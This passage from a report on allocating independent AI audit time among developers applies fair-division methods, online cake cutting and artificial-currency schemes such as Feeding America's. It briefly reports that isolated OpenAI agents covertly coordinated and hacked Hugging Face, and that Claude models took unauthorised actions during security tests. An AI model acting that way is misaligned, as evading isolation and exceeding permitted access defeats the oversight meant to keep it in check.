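Cake-cutting procedures can put a boundary anywhere, for example two thirds of the way through week 3. An operator that prefers whole weeks can treat them as 12 separate items and let the developers take turns picking one, a method called round-robin.

Suppose the developers pick in the order Alder, Birch, Cedar. Cedar has no preference and always takes the latest week left. In the first round, Alder picks week 1, Birch week 2 and Cedar week 12. In the second, they pick weeks 3, 4 and 11. Alder values all the remaining weeks equally, so it might pick week 5 next, after which Birch picks week 6 and Cedar week 10. In the last round they pick weeks 7, 8 and 9. Alder and Birch end up with 50 points each and Cedar with 40, and nobody envies anyone. If Cedar had picked early weeks instead, Alder would still have 50 points, but Birch could have ended up with 40.

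Other preferences make some envy unavoidable. If all three developers had Alder's preferences, Alder would get two early weeks and two later ones, worth 50 points, while Cedar would get only one early week and three later ones, worth 35. But if one early week were missing from Alder's four, they would be worth only 30 points to Cedar, and Cedar's envy would disappear. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2017), in *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, use this weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one item. For every i and j, some item g in j's bundle must satisfy:

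Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Aⱼ without g)

Round-robin always meets this standard. A developer that picks before a rival can't envy the rival, because in every round it could have taken the week the rival took next. A developer that picks after a rival can ignore the rival's first week. Each of its picks comes before the rival's pick in the following round, so it values its own weeks at least as much as the rival's remaining weeks.

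### Whether developers would pick honestly

Nobody can gain by picking dishonestly in the example, but round-robin isn't truthful in general. Suppose Alder's favourite were week 12, which no rival wanted, and its second choice were week 1, which Birch wanted most. If Alder picked honestly, it would take week 12 and lose week 1 to Birch, but it could get both by picking week 1 first.

No other rule solves this problem completely. Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, report that no truthful rule can guarantee envy-freeness up to one item if it hands out every item and makes no random choices, even with only two claimants. They credit the result to Amanatidis and colleagues, who worked out the form of every truthful rule that hands out all items between two claimants.

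In the simplest of these rules, each developer chooses from a fixed menu. Suppose Alder can choose weeks 1–3 or 4–6, Birch can choose weeks 7–9 or 10–12, and each also gets the weeks the other leaves. Alder takes 1–3 and Birch takes 7–9, which gives them totals of 75 and 60 points. Neither can gain by lying, because its choice doesn't affect which weeks the other leaves. The operator can also offer to exchange certain sets of weeks if both developers would benefit. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that truthful rules can use only menus and exchanges.

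Alder can secure all of weeks 1–3 whatever Birch says. If Birch wanted only those weeks, it would get nothing it valued, and it would still envy Alder even if one week were removed from Alder's share. Fairness up to one item requires that no claimant can secure two items at once, and truthful rules can't always guarantee this.

Psomas and Verma prove that round-robin does pass the weaker test of having no obvious lies. In Alder's best case, its rivals want other weeks, and honest picks bring it all its favourites. In its worst case, they want the same weeks in the same order, and passing over the best week left only lets a rival take it. Choosing whole weeks to maximise the product of the developers' points fails the test. A developer could claim to value only its favourite week, and the rule would tend to give it that week to avoid leaving it with zero points.

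### How long a slot should be

METR's recent work gives some idea of how long auditors need. Its longest job was the study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

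The joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had a four-week window, from 16 February to 16 March, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The public report followed in May. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a shorter investigation, which two METR staff and a Redwood Research contractor carried out after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

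| Job | Time | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | 6 days on site | 3 |
| Preliminary look at Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days of access | – |
| Test of a company's internal monitoring | 3 weeks | 1 or 2 |
| Risk assessment of four companies | 4 weeks, plus 2 months to publication | – |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | about 2.5 |

These are a few jobs by one evaluator, and calendar time differs from team-weeks. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about 28 person-weeks, or a little under five weeks for a team of six. But a larger team can't speed up everything, because interviews have to wait until the company's staff are free.

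Two weeks seems to be the shortest slot worth offering for a planned audit. One slot is enough for a preliminary evaluation, and two in a row are enough for a test of internal monitoring. A long study by a few people, like the one at Anthropic, doesn't fit into slots. An operator that wants several such studies should split its staff among the developers instead of scheduling slots.

Slot length also changes how much the picking order matters. The table shows what happens when the developers pick in the order Alder, Birch, Cedar, and what Alder would get if it picked last and both rivals shared its preferences.

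| Slot length | Points for Alder, Birch, Cedar | Visits | Alder's points if last among rivals with the same preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50, 50, 40 | 9 | 35 |
| 2 weeks | 50, 50, 40 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 weeks | 75, 35, 30 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 weeks | 80, 40, 40 | 3 | 20 |

Two-week slots give the three developers the same points as single weeks but take five visits instead of nine, which means fewer changeovers. However, a developer that picks last can do much worse than it would with single weeks. The operator should therefore rotate the order so that each developer picks first in one quarter out of three.

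### Models that arrive late

A developer may apply after the operator has promised weeks to others. *Online cake cutting* (Walsh, 2011) studies division among claimants who arrive one after another, such as astronomers booking time on a telescope. No procedure can guarantee every claimant a fair share, because at least one leaves with its piece before the last one arrives, and that piece may be the only part of the cake that the last one values.

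A latecomer can still get a fair share of what is left. Suppose that when claimant i arrives, it values the remaining cake at a fraction r of the total, and k claimants, including itself, are still waiting for their pieces. Walsh calls a procedure weakly proportional if it guarantees:

Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ (r/k) · Vᵢ(C)

Cut-and-choose can be adapted for developers that arrive one at a time. The first developer marks off a stretch of audit time that it considers a fair share. The next to arrive can take that stretch and leave. If it declines, the first developer takes the stretch and leaves. Whoever remains marks off a new stretch for the next arrival, and the last one remaining gets the rest of the time.

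If the developers arrive in the order Alder, Birch, Cedar, they get 40, 45 and 65 points, the same as with Even-Paz. Now suppose Cedar arrives first and Alder last:

1. Cedar marks off 0–4, which it values at 40 points.
2. Birch values that stretch at 60, so it takes it and leaves.
3. Cedar marks off 4–8, half of what remains.
4. Alder values 4–8 and 8–12 at 20 points each, so it gets 20 whichever it takes, and Cedar gets 40.

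Alder has only half of its original fair share, but the weeks left when it applied were worth just 40 points to it, and it got half of those points. The procedure also ensures that no developer envies a piece handed out while that developer was present, so Alder can envy Birch only for weeks Birch received before Alder applied.

Walsh tested the procedure on 10,000 problems for each group size, using randomly generated preferences. With eight claimants, the average piece was worth within about 20% of what ordinary cut-and-choose gave, but the worst-off claimant often did badly. An online version of the moving knife performed worse and was easier to exploit. With four or more claimants, two who are present can agree to stay silent until the knife has passed three quarters of the cake, then secretly share that piece.

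Applying early isn't always an advantage under these procedures. In one of Walsh's examples, a claimant who arrives one place earlier gets an eighth of the total value instead of a sixth. A developer might therefore delay its application. The operator can avoid most of this by setting one application deadline per quarter and using Walsh's procedure only for developers that miss it. The procedure also requires everyone to know how many claimants will come, although Walsh (2010), an earlier version of *Online Cake Cutting*, mentions cases where they know only an upper limit. There are so few frontier developers that the operator could make a good guess at the number.

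### Slipped launches, swaps and unused weeks

A slipped launch is easier to handle than an unexpected application, because the developer already has weeks to exchange. Suppose the calendar gives Alder weeks 1–3, Birch weeks 4–7 and Cedar weeks 8–12, and Alder's launch slips by a month. Alder now values weeks 5–8 at 20 points each and all others at 5, so its three weeks are worth only 15 points to it. Birch values weeks 1–3 at 45 points in total and weeks 5–7 at 30. If they swap those weeks, both end up with 60 points and Cedar keeps its 50. Birch has to be ready three weeks sooner, so Alder has to give enough notice.

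The operator should let developers swap only equal numbers of weeks. Otherwise a developer could pick weeks just to trade them. In the round-robin, Cedar could take week 3 and offer it to Alder for two late weeks. Alder and Cedar would each gain 10 points, but Birch might lose an early week as a result. Cedar would gain nothing from a one-for-one swap, because it values all weeks equally.

Carrying unused weeks over to the next quarter is riskier than swapping them. The next calendar will still have only 12 weeks, so any extra weeks for Alder would have to come from its rivals. Developers would also have a reason to book time they didn't need. A reasonable compromise is to give a developer some credit for weeks it returns early enough for another developer to use, and none for weeks it wastes.

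### Keeping time free for incidents

Two events in the summer of 2026 created audit work that nobody could have scheduled in advance. InfoQ reports that in the Hugging Face case, about 700 OpenAI agents supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate and coordinate. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for an independent review by METR, after Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests.

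Three people working six days is 18 person-days, or a little over half a week for a team of six. The investigators also had to write up their findings, and some incidents will be harder to investigate, so an operator might set aside one or two team-weeks per quarter. Reserving week 12 would lower a fair share from 40 points to 38.3 for Alder and Birch and to 36.7 for Cedar.

But a free week in December doesn't help with an incident in October. The operator could interrupt a planned audit and make up the lost time in week 12. If the interruption took Alder's week 3, Alder would lose 15 points, whereas Cedar wouldn't lose any. The operator could instead keep one of its six auditors free all quarter, but every developer would then lose a sixth of its points. While incidents are rare, developers lose fewer points if the operator interrupts an audit, and it can compensate the interrupted developer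 with an earlier pick next quarter.

An investigation shouldn't count against the developer's share of audit time, because counting it would discourage developers from reporting incidents. If no incident happens, the reserved week can go to a late applicant.

### Making developers pay for early weeks

Developers that meet every quarter can use points instead of money to get early weeks. The operator gives each developer a budget of these points for the year, called credits here to distinguish them from the points that measure how much a week is worth. Credits have no other use, and a developer that spends them on one quarter has fewer for the next.

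Suppose Alder and Birch each start the year with 40 credits and bid every quarter for the first pick of weeks. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. The table shows how many points the first pick is worth to each.

| Quarter | Worth to Alder | Worth to Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 |

If both bid what the pick is worth to them, Alder wins it in the first quarter for 10 credits, Birch wins it in the second for 5, and Alder wins it in the third for 20. In total, Alder gains 60 points and Birch 25.

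Suppose Alder exaggerates in the second quarter and bids 30. It wins, but it spends 25 credits on something worth only 5 points to it. That leaves it with 5 credits in the third quarter, when Birch outbids it. Alder's total gain falls from 60 points to 35. If claims had not used up credits, Alder could have claimed 30 every quarter and always picked first.

### Food banks that bid for truckloads

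Feeding America, a nonprofit that distributes donated food to food banks across the United States, has used a system of this kind since 2005. Before that, it assigned food centrally according to a measure of need, knowing little about what each food bank already had. Prendergast (2017), an economist who helped design the new system, describes how food banks began using a made-up currency called shares to bid every day for truckloads of food.

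The designers had to keep rich food banks from piling up shares and small ones from running out. Conversable Economist's *How Food Banks Use Markets* (2017) explains that each night the system redistributes the shares spent that day using a formula based on need, but gives none to food banks that have saved more than a certain number. Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor* adds that food banks can borrow shares without interest, bid jointly for a truckload or let Feeding America's staff bid for them. They can also bid negative amounts, so that they receive shares for taking food nobody wants.

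The bids revealed large differences in what food banks needed. In a note on Prendergast's article, the American Economic Association says that a food bank could get seven pounds of cheaper food, such as snacks, for one pound of more expensive food, such as cereal or meat. In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast finds that food banks chose very different food from what they used to receive. The supply of food also rose by roughly 100 million pounds around the time the system began, though timing alone doesn't prove that bidding caused all of it.

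Altmann, an economist at Oxford, compared the system with the old one using bidding data, and estimates that letting food banks choose was worth as much to them as 17.1% more food. The figure depends on a model of what food banks need, but it is consistent with Prendergast's findings. The system was still running in December 2025, when KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) described a food bank in Missouri winning a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares.

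### Setting the budgets

*Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) notes that universities have also used artificial currencies to allocate courses, and cloud-computing platforms have used them to allocate computing time. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer gave a general method for designing such currencies. It starts from an auction in which bidders would be truthful if they paid with money. The planner estimates how much each claimant would spend over all the rounds. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) explains that the planner gives each claimant about that much artificial currency at the start. The resulting mechanism is approximately truthful.

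The number of rounds matters because an honest claimant must be unlikely to run out of credits early. Over thousands of rounds, high and low spending balance out. But if a developer's spending varies from quarter to quarter by about as much as its average, its total over four independent quarters would typically miss the estimate by about half. One developer would run out of credits in the summer, while another would have plenty left in the last quarter and bid them all, even if it had little need for the first pick.

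The method also requires the planner to know exactly how every user's values are distributed, according to *To Spend or to Gain* (2024), and an audit operator wouldn't know this. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) says it is unclear how to adapt artificial currencies when the planner lacks this knowledge, and proposes checking claims afterwards instead. An audit operator can do this with launch dates.

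Budgets can at least reflect entitlements. In *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025), each claimant's budget is its share multiplied by the number of rounds. Every award uses at least one unit of currency, so the claimants together can't win more than the planner has to give.

The operator could also issue new credits every quarter and not let developers save them. In *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling*, published in November 2026, claimants spread a fixed budget across several items, and a lottery based on their credits decides who gets what. The paper proves a guarantee that holds at every equilibrium, so the operator doesn't have to rely on claimants reaching a good one. But with this design, exaggerating in one quarter doesn't reduce a developer's credits in the next.

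### Why developers are not like food banks

Food banks compete for food but share a purpose, while AI developers may gain from each other's delays. There are also so few frontier developers that one can track a rival's credits and try to exhaust them.

In the example, Birch could bid 29 in the first quarter instead of 10. Alder would still win but would pay 29 credits, leaving it with 11. Birch would then win the second quarter for 5 credits and the third for 11, and gain 45 points instead of 25. This is risky, because if Alder bid less than 29, Birch would have to pay for a pick it hardly wanted. But after a few rounds, Birch could learn roughly how high Alder bids. Two developers could also agree not to bid against each other, which food banks across a country would find much harder to arrange.

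Feeding America gives more shares to food banks in poorer areas, and those food banks spend them because they want food. An audit operator could similarly give more credits to developers of more dangerous models, but those developers might prefer not to spend them. This is another reason to fix each developer's number of weeks first and let credits affect only which weeks it gets.

The operator of a pool with three developers and four rounds a year doesn't need a full auction. It could give each developer one token a year to use to pick first in a quarter of its choice. If two developers use their tokens in the same quarter, the operator draws lots and the loser keeps its token. When no one uses a token, the order rotates. A developer that uses its token without an urgent need won't have it for a launch later in the year, and no rival can make it use more than one token.
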